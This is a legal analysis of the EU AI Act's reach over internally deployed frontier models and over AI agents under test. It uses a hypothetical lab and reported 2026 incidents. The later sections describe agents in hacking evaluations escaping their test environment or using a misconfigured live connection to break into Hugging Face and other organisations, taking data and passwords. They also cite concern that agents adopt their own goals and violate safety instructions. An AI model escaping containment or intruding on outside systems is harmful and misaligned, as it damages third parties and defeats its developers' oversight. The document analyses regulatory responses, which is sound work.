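The review group said it was reasonable to expect the attack to improve soon. It still advised companies to keep moving to the new standards, because the older encryption was easier for a quantum computer to break. Germany's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to make the same move promptly, and the Commission said it shared American agencies' concerns, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). European authorities could reach these conclusions from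 the published papers, so a late warning probably did little harm in this case, but it would have done much more if the attack on the new standards had been practical.

### Who should learn of a flaw, and when?

European critics object to who receives access and to who decides. CEPS argues that if the Union has to ask a private American laboratory for permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure, it is "queuing" for the technology and has no part in shaping it. The US government then showed that it could block access overnight. CEPS also points out that Anthropic first shared Mythos with some of the companies best able to defend themselves, while smaller organisations had to wait.

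The wait matters more if openly available models catch up quickly. CEPS estimates that defenders have about six months after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model before it appears in an open one. Part of its evidence is that the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. That is weak evidence about hacking, since people can like the answers of a model that can't break into a network. CEPS also says that ENISA had recently received Mythos, but the Commission confirmed two weeks later that the agency still had no effective access.

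The case for restricting access is that details of an unpatched flaw help an attacker as much as a defender, and each new recipient is another place they could be stolen from. In May, a journalist asked the Commission what safeguards it would put in place if it got access to a powerful model, and The Decoder reports that Regnier gave no specifics. In October, attackers used AI in a campaign against the Commission. An agency also cannot repair most software. If Mythos finds a flaw in Windows, Microsoft has to write the patch, and telling 27 governments first would not speed that up.

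Security specialists made a similar argument against the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2023, when dozens signed an open letter opposing a draft duty to report exploited flaws within 24 hours, often before a patch existed. They warned that governments would hold a list of unpatched flaws that hackers would want to steal and intelligence services might want to use. Legislators kept the deadline but allowed response teams to delay sharing reports in exceptional cases. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that this rule had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' greater use of previously unknown flaws.

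A duty to send every finding to ENISA could also bury urgent warnings under thousands of minor or mistaken ones. Help Net Security expects AI to produce vulnerability reports faster than many organisations can check them and fix the flaws.

These concerns explain why Anthropic kept the group small, but they do not fully explain whom it chose. It gave Mythos Preview to American security departments, even though intelligence services everywhere have reasons to exploit flaws as well as fix them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said he wanted to make Mythos available to governments allied with the United States, which would include most of the Union's members.

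The argument for keeping a flaw secret from a company like Vliet is especially weak. Vliet has to know about the flaw to repair it, so a private warning adds little risk. There are good security reasons to limit how many agencies receive details of unrepaired flaws, but they hardly justify leaving the software's maker uninformed.

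## Does the Act cover models used only inside the company that built them?

Anthropic was already using the Claude models that found weaknesses in two encryption standards before customers had access to them. This is called internal deployment, which means a company makes a model available only inside the company, for work such as writing code, analysing data or doing AI research. It can last for months before a release, and some models are never released.

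The AI Act can probably cover a model used only inside the company that built it, but something must also connect the model's use to the Union. A developer that keeps the work in San Francisco can often avoid that connection.

### Months of work before a release

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects examples of internal use before release from developers' own documents. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. In 2026 Anthropic reported that it had used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before releasing it, and that its staff had worked with several versions of Opus 4.6 during training. The paper also cites METR, a research group that tests frontier models, which found in February and March 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

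Other models are never meant for customers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

A model used inside the company can be more dangerous than the version customers later get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, trained to comply with any request. Developers may also let a model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. If something goes wrong, no customers or outside researchers are there to notice.

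Of the ways a company can use its models internally, AI research worries specialists most. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had made training those models more efficient. If AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors, capabilities could grow faster than people can check them. The important decisions would then come long before a product launch.

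### Two verbs for systems, one for models

Article 2(1)(a) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Article 3(63) also excludes models still used for research, development or prototyping. Unlike California's law on frontier models, the Act never mentions internal deployment by name.

A developer can argue from these provisions that its model is not on any market because it has supplied the model to nobody. It can add that legislators could have applied the term "putting into service" to models too if they had wanted to cover a company's own use of them.

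Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Union maintains its rules already give regulators the tools they need, but legal experts question how far those powers extend. Andrš thinks models that a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, takes a narrower view in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, an article summarised by the business news site PYMNTS. He regards internal research models and testing before release as generally outside the Act. He adds that the Digital Services Act offers little help when a model is an internal tool and not part of a platform which that law regulates.

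### Four ways to reach an internal system

Matteo Pistillo makes the most detailed case for coverage, which he first set out in a memorandum for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises that memorandum and calls the question open. Pistillo gives four ways the Act could cover internal use, all of which concern AI systems rather than models alone. They could still cover a model connected to a company's files and tools, because such a model is normally part of a system, such as a coding agent.

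**Own use.** Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". Pistillo reads "supply" as making available, so a company puts an agent into service when it gives its staff in the Union access to it. This is the strongest of the four routes because a company using a system it built fits the words "own use" exactly. Its weakness is that the use must be in the Union.

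Article 3(10) covers supply for use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity". Pistillo notes that, under the Commission's Blue Guide, commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context. The Union's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation goes further and includes goods for use in a trader's own business. On that basis, a company could place an agent on the market by using it for its own work.

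Pistillo's reading stretches the words too far. The deforestation law defines the phrase to include a trader's own use, while the AI Act does not, which suggests that the AI Act's legislators may not have wanted the same result. His reading would also leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Pistillo acknowledges that problem and accepts that his reading departs from the natural meaning of the words.

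Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the Union, and the definition of a deployer does not exclude a company that uses its own product under its own authority. Pistillo suggests that staff in Europe who use a foreign employer's internal coding agent could be deployers. But engineers normally use their employer's tools under the employer's authority, so the company is the more likely deployer, and whether an American company with a branch in Dublin is "located" in the Union is open to dispute. A separate Irish subsidiary fits the definition better. Even then, only a deployer's duties would apply, and these are much lighter than a provider's and do not extend to the model.

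Article 2(1)(c) covers AI systems operated from outside the Union when their output is used in the Union. Pistillo imagines a foreign company that runs an AI research system abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe, who use them in their work. The literal wording fits this case, but point (c) does not apply to models.

Any of these routes may bring an internal system under the Act without requiring much of its developer, because the duties for systems depend on how they are used. A coding agent, for example, usually falls into the lowest risk level, however powerful its model. These routes therefore matter to a frontier developer mainly if they also trigger the duties for models.

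### From the system to the model

Under Recital 97, a company's own model counts as placed on the market once the company puts a system containing it into service. Pistillo argues that most serious internal use at frontier companies meets this condition. A model cannot run experiments or edit code until someone connects it to computers, data and permissions, and by then it is part of a system.

Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion, but they rely on Pistillo's work, so their paper adds little independent support. On this argument, the Act leaves out only models that a company has not yet built into a working system.

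The argument depends heavily on a recital. In *Casa Fleischhandels*, a 1989 judgment that Pistillo cites, the Court of Justice held that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. A developer would say that a recital therefore cannot turn private use into a market transaction. The Commission would answer that the recital only explains what Article 3(9) means.

The recital also supports the Commission's position by exempting some internal uses from the duties for models. That exemption would have no purpose if internal use could never bring a model under the Act, so legislators evidently thought that it sometimes could.

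Pistillo also argues that excluding internal models would produce an absurd result, because weaker technology would face more regulation than stronger technology. The Act could cover a company that uses a narrow model, built for one task, inside an internal system, but not a company that uses a far more capable general-purpose model in the same way.

Under Article 2(1)(a), excluding a general-purpose model need not exclude the system around it. Both companies would have put a system into service, and both systems would face the same rules, so the contrast between the companies is less sharp than it appears. The gap is that nobody would have to carry out the assessments Article 55 requires for the most capable models. That is a good reason to read the Act broadly where its words allow, but it does not justify reading in words that Article 2(1)(a) lacks.

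### The exception for internal processes

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission applies the same two conditions in its account of its guidelines.

A model that summarises a company's meetings would normally qualify for the exception. A model that ranks job applicants would not, because it affects their rights. A model that filters every message customers send to a chatbot would not qualify either, if the company could not safely run the chatbot without it. Models used for AI research are harder to classify. A model that designs experiments for next year's product may be very valuable to the company, but the company can provide this year's product without it.

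The recital's next sentence may deny frontier developers this exception. It provides that, because of their potential harm, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Since this directly follows the exception, it is natural to read it as limiting the exception to models without systemic risk. A company that used a model with systemic risk only internally would then still have a provider's duties.

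A developer would argue from the word "relevant" that the sentence only gives a model with systemic risk extra duties once the Act applies to it for some other reason. The Commission's short account does not settle the point, because it states the two conditions without singling out models with systemic risk. The broader reading is more convincing, because "always" would otherwise add very little. But even on that reading, the duties apply only if the model is on the Union market or the recital treats it as being there.

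### Models built for science

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". At first sight, this could exempt every model used in a research department.

The exemption for scientific research covers only models that a company built specifically for science and uses for nothing else, so a general model that also writes marketing copy does not qualify. Under recital 25, other systems remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research. The recital also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which suggests that commercial work to improve the next model counts as product-oriented. Kwon and Casper take the same view.

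The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the Union's chemicals regulation, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. REACH has separate rules for research aimed at developing a product, including trials in a pilot plant. He concludes that both the scale and the purpose of the work should matter in classifying AI research.

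He gives two examples of models that were not meant to become products. One is the "model organism", a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. The other is a small OpenAI model, similar to the old GPT-2, in which the researchers forced most of the weights to zero to make its inner workings easier to follow. By contrast, he counts finding ways to get more work out of training processors as product-oriented.

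Purpose is the more useful of Pistillo's two tests. Scale is harder to apply because AI has no obvious unit of measurement equivalent to a tonne, and he concedes that some pure science is enormous, such as the experiments at the CERN particle collider. The Union's data protection law also defines scientific research broadly, including applied and privately funded work. Purpose can also be hard to judge, because a company may discover a new way for models to learn and then use it in its next product. But most frontier models fail the purpose test anyway, because their developers did not build them only for science.

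A company that trains a model solely to study how models deceive people has a good claim to the exemption. If the same model also improves the company's commercial products, calling it a research model will not secure the exemption. Pistillo does not settle whether the exemption applies when a company puts a general model inside a system built only for science. The word "or" in Article 2(6) might mean that the system is exempt but the model is not.

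### Work that comes before deployment

The general exemption in Article 2(8) for research, testing and development before deployment covers work done on the model, such as training it and checking its answers, but not work the model later does for the company.

Even supporters of covering internal models disagree about how much this exemption includes. Apollo Research's 2025 summary lists pre-training and later training among the activities outside the Act. In a 2026 chapter, Pistillo says it is unclear whether the exemption includes all of these activities or only some. Pistillo's caution seems right, because Article 55 requires providers of covered models to deal with risks from development as well.

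The larger problem is deciding when development ends. Software companies routinely test a product by having their own staff use it, and Anthropic described early versions of Opus 4.6 as for both internal use and evaluation. Because a model may move gradually from experiments into daily work with no clear moment of deployment, as Kwon and Casper observe, a developer could call the whole period testing.

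Calling internal use "testing" becomes less credible as the company comes to depend on the results. Fifty engineers who try an agent for a week and report its mistakes are testing it. But after three months of merging the agent's code into its products, the company is using the agent in its business, even though it may still be learning about the agent's faults.

Article 3(63) gives developers a stronger argument than either exemption. It excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are on the market, and does not require the research to be scientific. A model used mainly to do AI research literally fits that wording. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for that "sole" purpose, but the word does not appear in the article itself.

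The exclusion ends when a company places the model on the market, and Pistillo relies on recital 97 to show that internal use can count as doing so. But the recital applies to general-purpose models, and a developer can say that the exclusion keeps its research model from being one yet, which makes the argument circular. A court could resolve this by deciding that the exclusion in Article 3(63), like the one in Article 2(8), covers only models still under development, not models that have become tools. That reading fits the Act's purpose better, though the wording does not require it.

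Huijts's conclusion is therefore persuasive for a model that its developer is still testing, but less so for an agent that employees use every day, particularly if their work is unrelated to research.

### What connects San Francisco to the Union?

Even if a court accepts that internal use can bring a model under the Act, the company must still have put the system into service in the Union or placed the model on the Union market. This territorial condition matters as much as whether the model leaves the company, which is the focus of most discussion of internal deployment.

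An engineer in San Francisco who uses a model on servers in Texas does neither. The company is using the system itself, but not "in the Union", and recital 97 cannot make that use count as supply on the European market. Selling a different model in Europe does not by itself change this, because the Act applies to each model separately.

Staff in Europe are the clearest connection between an internal model and the Union. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, and if either gave engineers there access to an internal agent, it would arguably be putting that agent into service for its own use in the Union. Pistillo acknowledges that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear. One employee logging in from a hotel in Rome seems very unlikely to be enough, but a permanent team probably would be.

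A developer that wants to avoid the Act could deny its European staff access to the model. This would make those staff less productive without making the model safer, since their colleagues in California could still use it.

The second possible connection is a product sold in Europe that depends on the internal model. The Commission's guidelines give this some support, because their example of internal use omits the words "on the Union market". The Commission could argue that the Act covers a model that is essential to a product sold in Europe, even if every employee who uses the model is in America. But the guidelines cannot remove a condition that legislators put in Article 2(1)(a). The Commission's argument is much stronger when the model is used to provide the service in Europe than when it was used to make the product beforehand.

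### An unreleased model behind a European product

Tamarack, a hypothetical laboratory in San Francisco, sells a model, Cedar, in Europe. It also has a more capable model, Hazel, which only its engineers in California use. Hazel took more than 10^25 operations to train, so the Act would presume it to have systemic risk if the rules for models applied.

If Tamarack made Hazel and Cedar from the same large pre-training run, the Commission would treat Hazel as a version of a model already on the Union market. Cedar's risk assessment would then have to take Hazel into account, even if Tamarack used Hazel only internally. The same may be true of many internal models, including helpful-only versions of models that customers already use. The harder cases below assume that Hazel had its own pre-training run.

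**Hazel writes code for Cedar.** Tamarack's engineers use Hazel to write the website through which customers reach Cedar. Some of that code runs in browsers in Lyon, so Europeans literally use Hazel's output. The law firm Slaughter and May warns that the boundary between intended and incidental downstream use of output in the Union is uncertain. Tamarack knows that its European customers will run the code, which makes the use look intended. Point (c) could therefore apply to the coding agent that contains Hazel, but the rules for systems require little of such an agent.

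The duties for models probably do not apply. Tamarack put the agent into service in California, so there was no event in the Union to which recital 97 could apply. The Commission could reply that Tamarack cannot provide Cedar without Hazel. That argument is more plausible than it once was. Kwon and Casper report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. But a model can write most of a company's code without being essential, if the engineers could use Cedar or a competitor's model instead.

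Hazel helps to train Cedar by writing practice problems, grading Cedar's answers and suggesting changes to the training method. Cedar would not exist in its present form without this help. But Tamarack could switch Hazel off on the day it launches Cedar, and Cedar would work the same for customers in Europe.

If "providing" a product includes making it, Hazel may be essential to providing Cedar. Product-safety law suggests a narrower reading, because it applies to a lift sold in Europe but not to the machine tools in the foreign factory that made it. Hazel resembles a machine tool, although it can pass its own faults on to the product. The Act's duties for models probably do not apply to Hazel unless it has a European team or some other connection to Europe.

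**Tamarack now uses Hazel to screen every request to Cedar and block the dangerous ones.** Some of these requests come from customers in Lyon, who never deal with Hazel directly. Hazel's use is no longer a purely internal process, because Hazel is now a component of a service that Tamarack supplies in the Union. Recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as being on the market, so the duties for models very probably apply, wherever the servers are.

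Finally, Tamarack gives engineers in Dublin an agent built on Hazel. It has then put a system into service for its own use in the Union. If the engineers work for an Irish subsidiary, Tamarack has arguably supplied the system to a separate deployer there. Recital 97 then supports treating Hazel as placed on the market. Because Hazel has systemic risk, Tamarack may be unable to use the exception for internal processes.

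The case for applying the duties is somewhat stronger than the case against. Tamarack would probably rely on Article 3(63) and argue that Hazel is still a research model. That defence would be stronger if the Dublin team did only research than if it used Hazel to fix bugs for customers.

### What the AI Office would see

If the Act applied to Hazel, Tamarack would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and recital 110 mentions models that train other models. If Tamarack had signed the Code, it would have to examine the use that makes Hazel valuable to it.

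Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to learn little even then. A signatory's detailed Model Report is due when the company places a model on the market, so they think that, for internal models, the Office would mainly see the company's general risk framework. This fits poorly with their own view of recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing Hazel on the market, it should trigger the report as well.

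Their concern about later changes is stronger, because the company is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment. An internal model may get new tools one week and more training the next. Each change can look minor even when together they make the model much more capable, and outsiders see no new public version that might lead them to ask questions.

The Office may also learn about Hazel through Cedar, even if the Act does not apply to Hazel. Under the Code, the development plans in Cedar's Model Report must cover any use of other AI models. If the report mentioned an unnamed internal model that grades Cedar's answers, the Commission would have a reason to ask under Article 91 how that grading affects Cedar's safety. Tamarack would have to answer, but it could still decline to explain what else Hazel can do.

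## Does the Act apply when a model under test breaks into outside systems?

Tamarack's internal model reaches outsiders only if Tamarack allows it. But in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic that were being tested for hacking ability got onto the internet and, without their developers' permission, broke into other organisations' systems.

In October, a Commission official said that the AI Act applies once an escaped model affects the Union market. The Act's text gives this view little support. The Commission has a much better case if the model, or another version of it, was already on sale in Europe.

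### The break-ins

OpenAI's case began on 9 July, during an evaluation of how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the agents got out of their isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them with the test. More than 700 agents, built on two OpenAI models, took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the agents took data and passwords.

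Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. According to KultureGeek, these models did not have to break out of their test environment, because a setup error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left the supposedly simulated environment connected to the real internet.

Some of the models were closer to release than others. Andrš notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the Claude models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the earliest tests to April. By the time Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, it had released Opus 4.7 to customers and Mythos 5 to selected partners. But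 the legal answer depends on whether each model was on the Union market on the day of its test, which is harder to establish.

The link to Europe is clearer in OpenAI's case. Hugging Face is an American company that operates worldwide, and the break-in also affected customers in the Union, according to the Euronews report that Bot Mutiny relays. It is unclear how badly, because Hardwareluxx reports that the agents left Hugging Face's other customer-facing models, datasets and software packages untouched. In the autumn, the Commission was still trying to find out whether any of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered was in the Union.

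### From briefings to formal questions

The Commission could not yet demand anything when these break-ins happened. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with silence (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before making them public. One official said the Commission might follow up "more formally", The Indian Express reported.

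The Commission's general requests on safety followed in August. The European Commission says the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about losses of control, how well people can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reports that Henna Virkkunen told the panel about incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The experts warned her that many incidents might go unreported.

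At an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but she did not name any companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked such requests to the summer's break-ins. It reported that the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

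These reports probably combine two rounds of questions. The topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those of the August requests described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. She also told reporters there that requests had gone to all major AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*.

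The Commission seems to have sent its formal questions about the break-ins later. In Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific new questions the previous Friday, 6 November. Earlier reports suggest October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies, and Bloomberg also dates the Commission's questions about the break-ins to that month. The Commission may have asked informally first. But 6 November is the better date for the formal questions, since it comes from the commissioner in charge and fits KultureGeek's count of two requests to each company.

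The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. This may be consistent with what officials said in July, because by November she was also talking about later incidents and other companies.

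In October, Euronews called this an investigation. Punto Informatico wrote that Virkkunen had confirmed an investigation in Dublin, but in her quoted remarks she mentioned only requests. In November she described investigations as a possible later step, and in early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The Commission can use a request to gather facts, but it must open formal proceedings before it can impose a fine. The implementing regulation on the Future of Life Institute's site has separate rules for opening them.

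### The Commission's position and its critics

Speaking anonymously, an official explained the Commission's position to Euronews: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the Union market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

That comparison does not help the Commission much. Biosafety rules govern how a laboratory contains a virus, so a laboratory can break them before anything leaks. If the AI Act applied only from the moment of escape, it would not require a developer to contain the model beforehand. The Commission could object to how the developer reported the escape and dealt with the damage, but not to the careless test that caused it.

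The Commission could also make a broader argument, because a provider's duties extend to risks from development. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument concerns what the companies did before the escape, so it would let the Commission examine the test itself.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks legislators never foresaw such escapes, and that it is a stretch to say a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. His view, which Huijts broadly shares, is persuasive for unreleased models, but some of the models in these tests may already have been on the market.

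### An escape is not a sale

A company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, but Hugging Face received no model that it could use or pass on. Agents sent commands to Hugging Face's systems, while the models behind them presumably kept running on computers OpenAI controlled.

An intrusion by a model under test is not supply, even though OpenAI tests its models for commercial reasons. Similarly, if a prototype car leaves a test track and hits a garden wall, the manufacturer has not supplied the car to the wall's owner.

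The official's phrase about the Union market seems to come from the definition of systemic risk, which helps determine which risks a provider must manage but not who is a provider. If harm in Europe were enough to make a developer a provider, a laboratory that had never offered anything there would become subject to Article 55 as soon as one of its agents broke into a server in Frankfurt. It would immediately be in breach of duties it previously had no reason to perform.

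The rules on putting into service and on output used in the Union do not solve the problem, because they cover AI systems, not models. It would also be odd to say that the victim of a break-in is using the agent's output.

A leak of the model itself would be a harder case. If an agent copied its model's weights to a public repository and companies in Europe downloaded them, the model would be available in Europe in the ordinary sense of the word. But "supply" normally implies that someone chose to provide the thing, and the developer could argue that it lost its model much as a company loses goods to a thief.

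### Testing in real-world conditions

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to testing before release if the testing complies with applicable Union law and is not done in real-world conditions.

These cases seem to fall outside the Act's definition of real-world testing, although the agents entered real systems. Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. A typical example would be a hospital trying out diagnostic software on patients before the software goes on sale. The definition refers to AI systems rather than models, and it seems to cover only planned real-world tests, whereas OpenAI planned to test its agents in isolation.

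Anthropic's case is somewhat closer to the definition, because the test environment had a live internet connection from the start. The Commission could argue that whether an environment is simulated is a question of fact, whatever the company intended, and that the Court of Justice usually interprets exemptions narrowly. But Anthropic was measuring hacking ability, so it would be difficult to show that the tests were meant to check conformity with the Act.

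Even if the Commission won this argument, it would only have removed an exemption. It would still have to show that the model was on the Union market, which for an unreleased model again depends on whether the model was supplied.

Other laws may apply even if the AI Act does not, which is why the condition about Union law matters. Data protection law may be relevant if agents take personal data. The Union's directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access, but it is possible that nobody at either company intended these break-ins. In the United States, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

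### Models that were already on the market

The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers a model only until its release, so the Act already applies to a released model that its provider is still testing. This is the Commission's best argument for applying the Act, because the Commission would not have to treat the model's escape as a release.

| Model under test | Does Article 2(8) exclude the test? | The Commission's best argument |
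|---|---|---|
| On the Union market on the day of the test | No | The provider failed to assess or reduce the model's risks |
| Unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a model on the market | Probably not, under the Commission's guidelines | Both versions are one model, so the provider's duties cover both |
| Unreleased model from its own pre-training run, later released in the Union | Yes, at the time | The provider must take the escape into account when it assesses the model for release |
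| Unreleased model from its own pre-training run, never released in the Union | Yes | The escape is relevant to the safety of another model that the Act covers |

If Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 after releasing it in Europe, the first row applies. If it tested the model before then, the second or third row may apply. Which row covers Mythos 5 is less clear because its release was restricted. The internal models could fall into any of the last three rows. To determine which row applies, the Commission needs to know which models caused the incidents, as it has asked, but also when each test took place and which models share a pre-training run.

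The last row could still matter for OpenAI, which sells other models in Europe and must keep them secure. If the test environment shared infrastructure with those models, the Commission could ask whether agents that escaped the test could also have reached the models' weights. An escape would be a good reason to ask, though it would not prove that the weights were poorly protected.

Article 55 does not make every escape an infringement, so for a covered model the Commission would still have to show that the provider had done something wrong. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, offers some support for such a finding. The panel's default interpretation of the Hugging Face break-in is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more worried, however, that current training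 methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly violate safety instructions.

The first explanation would be more useful to the Commission in court, because judges can compare a test environment with ordinary security practice. They would find it much harder to say what a careful developer should have done about agents' goals, since researchers do not yet have a reliable solution.

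The Commission gained its power to fine providers only on 2 August, after the break-ins that the two companies disclosed in July, so the companies could invoke the ban on retroactive penalties in the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on weaknesses that continued after that date, on later incidents, or on misleading answers to its questions. A company might also be able to rely on the later deadline for older models.

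### Was there a serious incident?

The Commission could rely on the duty to report serious incidents only if the developer is the provider of a covered model and the incident led to one of the harms that the Act lists. Article 3(49) does not also require that the AI system involved was on the market.

The Hugging Face break-in does not fit that list easily. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. The Commission could argue that the break-in seriously harmed property, for example if Hugging Face had to spend heavily to repair its systems. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said in Dublin that the incidents so far "aren't that major". He runs a competitor with incidents of its own and was not applying the Act's definition, but a developer would probably make a similar argument.

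An infringement of rules that protect fundamental rights is the more promising category. The Charter protects personal data, so the Commission would have an argument if the agents took data about people in the Union. The password theft reported by DN would not prove that they did, since some credentials belong to machines or software and identify nobody. The Commission would need to know whose data the agents took and whether taking it broke a Union rule.

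Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the companies must always report an incident, but Article 55 requires them to report only serious ones. Her statement that both companies had reported also does not show whether they did so under the Act, under the Code of Practice or voluntarily.

### What the signatories promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which fits these cases better because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself. The officials' account of early briefings suggests the companies told the Commission fairly quickly, but it does not show whether they met the Code's five-day deadline.

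Testing a model's hacking ability also involves several risks that signatories have promised to address, including loss of control and AI models that act as insiders. The Commission could ask a company why it considered its test environment secure enough for such models, and whether the company has updated its model reports since the break-ins.

But the Code cannot extend the Act to a model that the Act does not cover. For a covered model, the Commission could use a broken promise as evidence that the company failed in its duties under Article 55. A signatory that ignored the Code would also find it hard to use the Code to show that it had complied with those duties.

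Companies that have not signed have a narrower reporting duty. This could matter in practice, because Virkkunen's October list of incidents included at least one at Meta, which has not signed.

### The dispute in December 2026

By early December, the Commission had not found a breach or opened proceedings, though it was reportedly preparing to open them. Campaign organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell had urged European leaders to go further. According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The AI Office's safety team, which had 38 people in July according to Soares, would have to divide its time between these cases and its other work.

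A court is unlikely to settle the dispute soon. In *IBM*, a 1981 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company could challenge the Commission's final decision but not its decision to open proceedings. If the same rule applies here, OpenAI and Anthropic would normally have to wait for a fine or another binding decision before judges considered whether the Act covers these tests. They could seek an earlier ruling by refusing to answer a request and challenging the resulting fine, but that would be risky.

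The judges would first have to establish when each model reached the Union market and whether any of the internal models shared a pre-training run with one already there. They would then have to reconcile Article 55, which covers risks from development, with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release. The most natural reading requires a provider to deal with those risks once it releases the model, without making every earlier test subject to the Act.

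The official's theory would matter only for a model with no other connection to the Union market. For such a model, Scannell's reading is more convincing, even if the agents caused serious damage in Europe.

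## Can the EU enforce an order or a fine against a company outside its borders?

The Commission should be able to collect any fine it imposes on OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins, because both companies have offices in Dublin and customers across the Union. A developer with no office, customers or bank account in Europe could refuse to pay. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has refused to pay European data protection fines since 2022.

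### How large can a fine be?

Article 101, in the European Commission's consolidated text, caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The often-quoted ceiling of 7% or €35 million applies to prohibited practices such as social scoring, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended law. OpenAI could therefore risk a fine of up to 7% of turnover if ChatGPT broke one of the prohibitions, but only up to 3% if the company neglected its duties for the underlying model.

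The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller companies. A company with annual turnover of €5 million could therefore owe three times that amount. Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, limits small companies' fines to the lower of its two figures, but Article 101 has no such rule.

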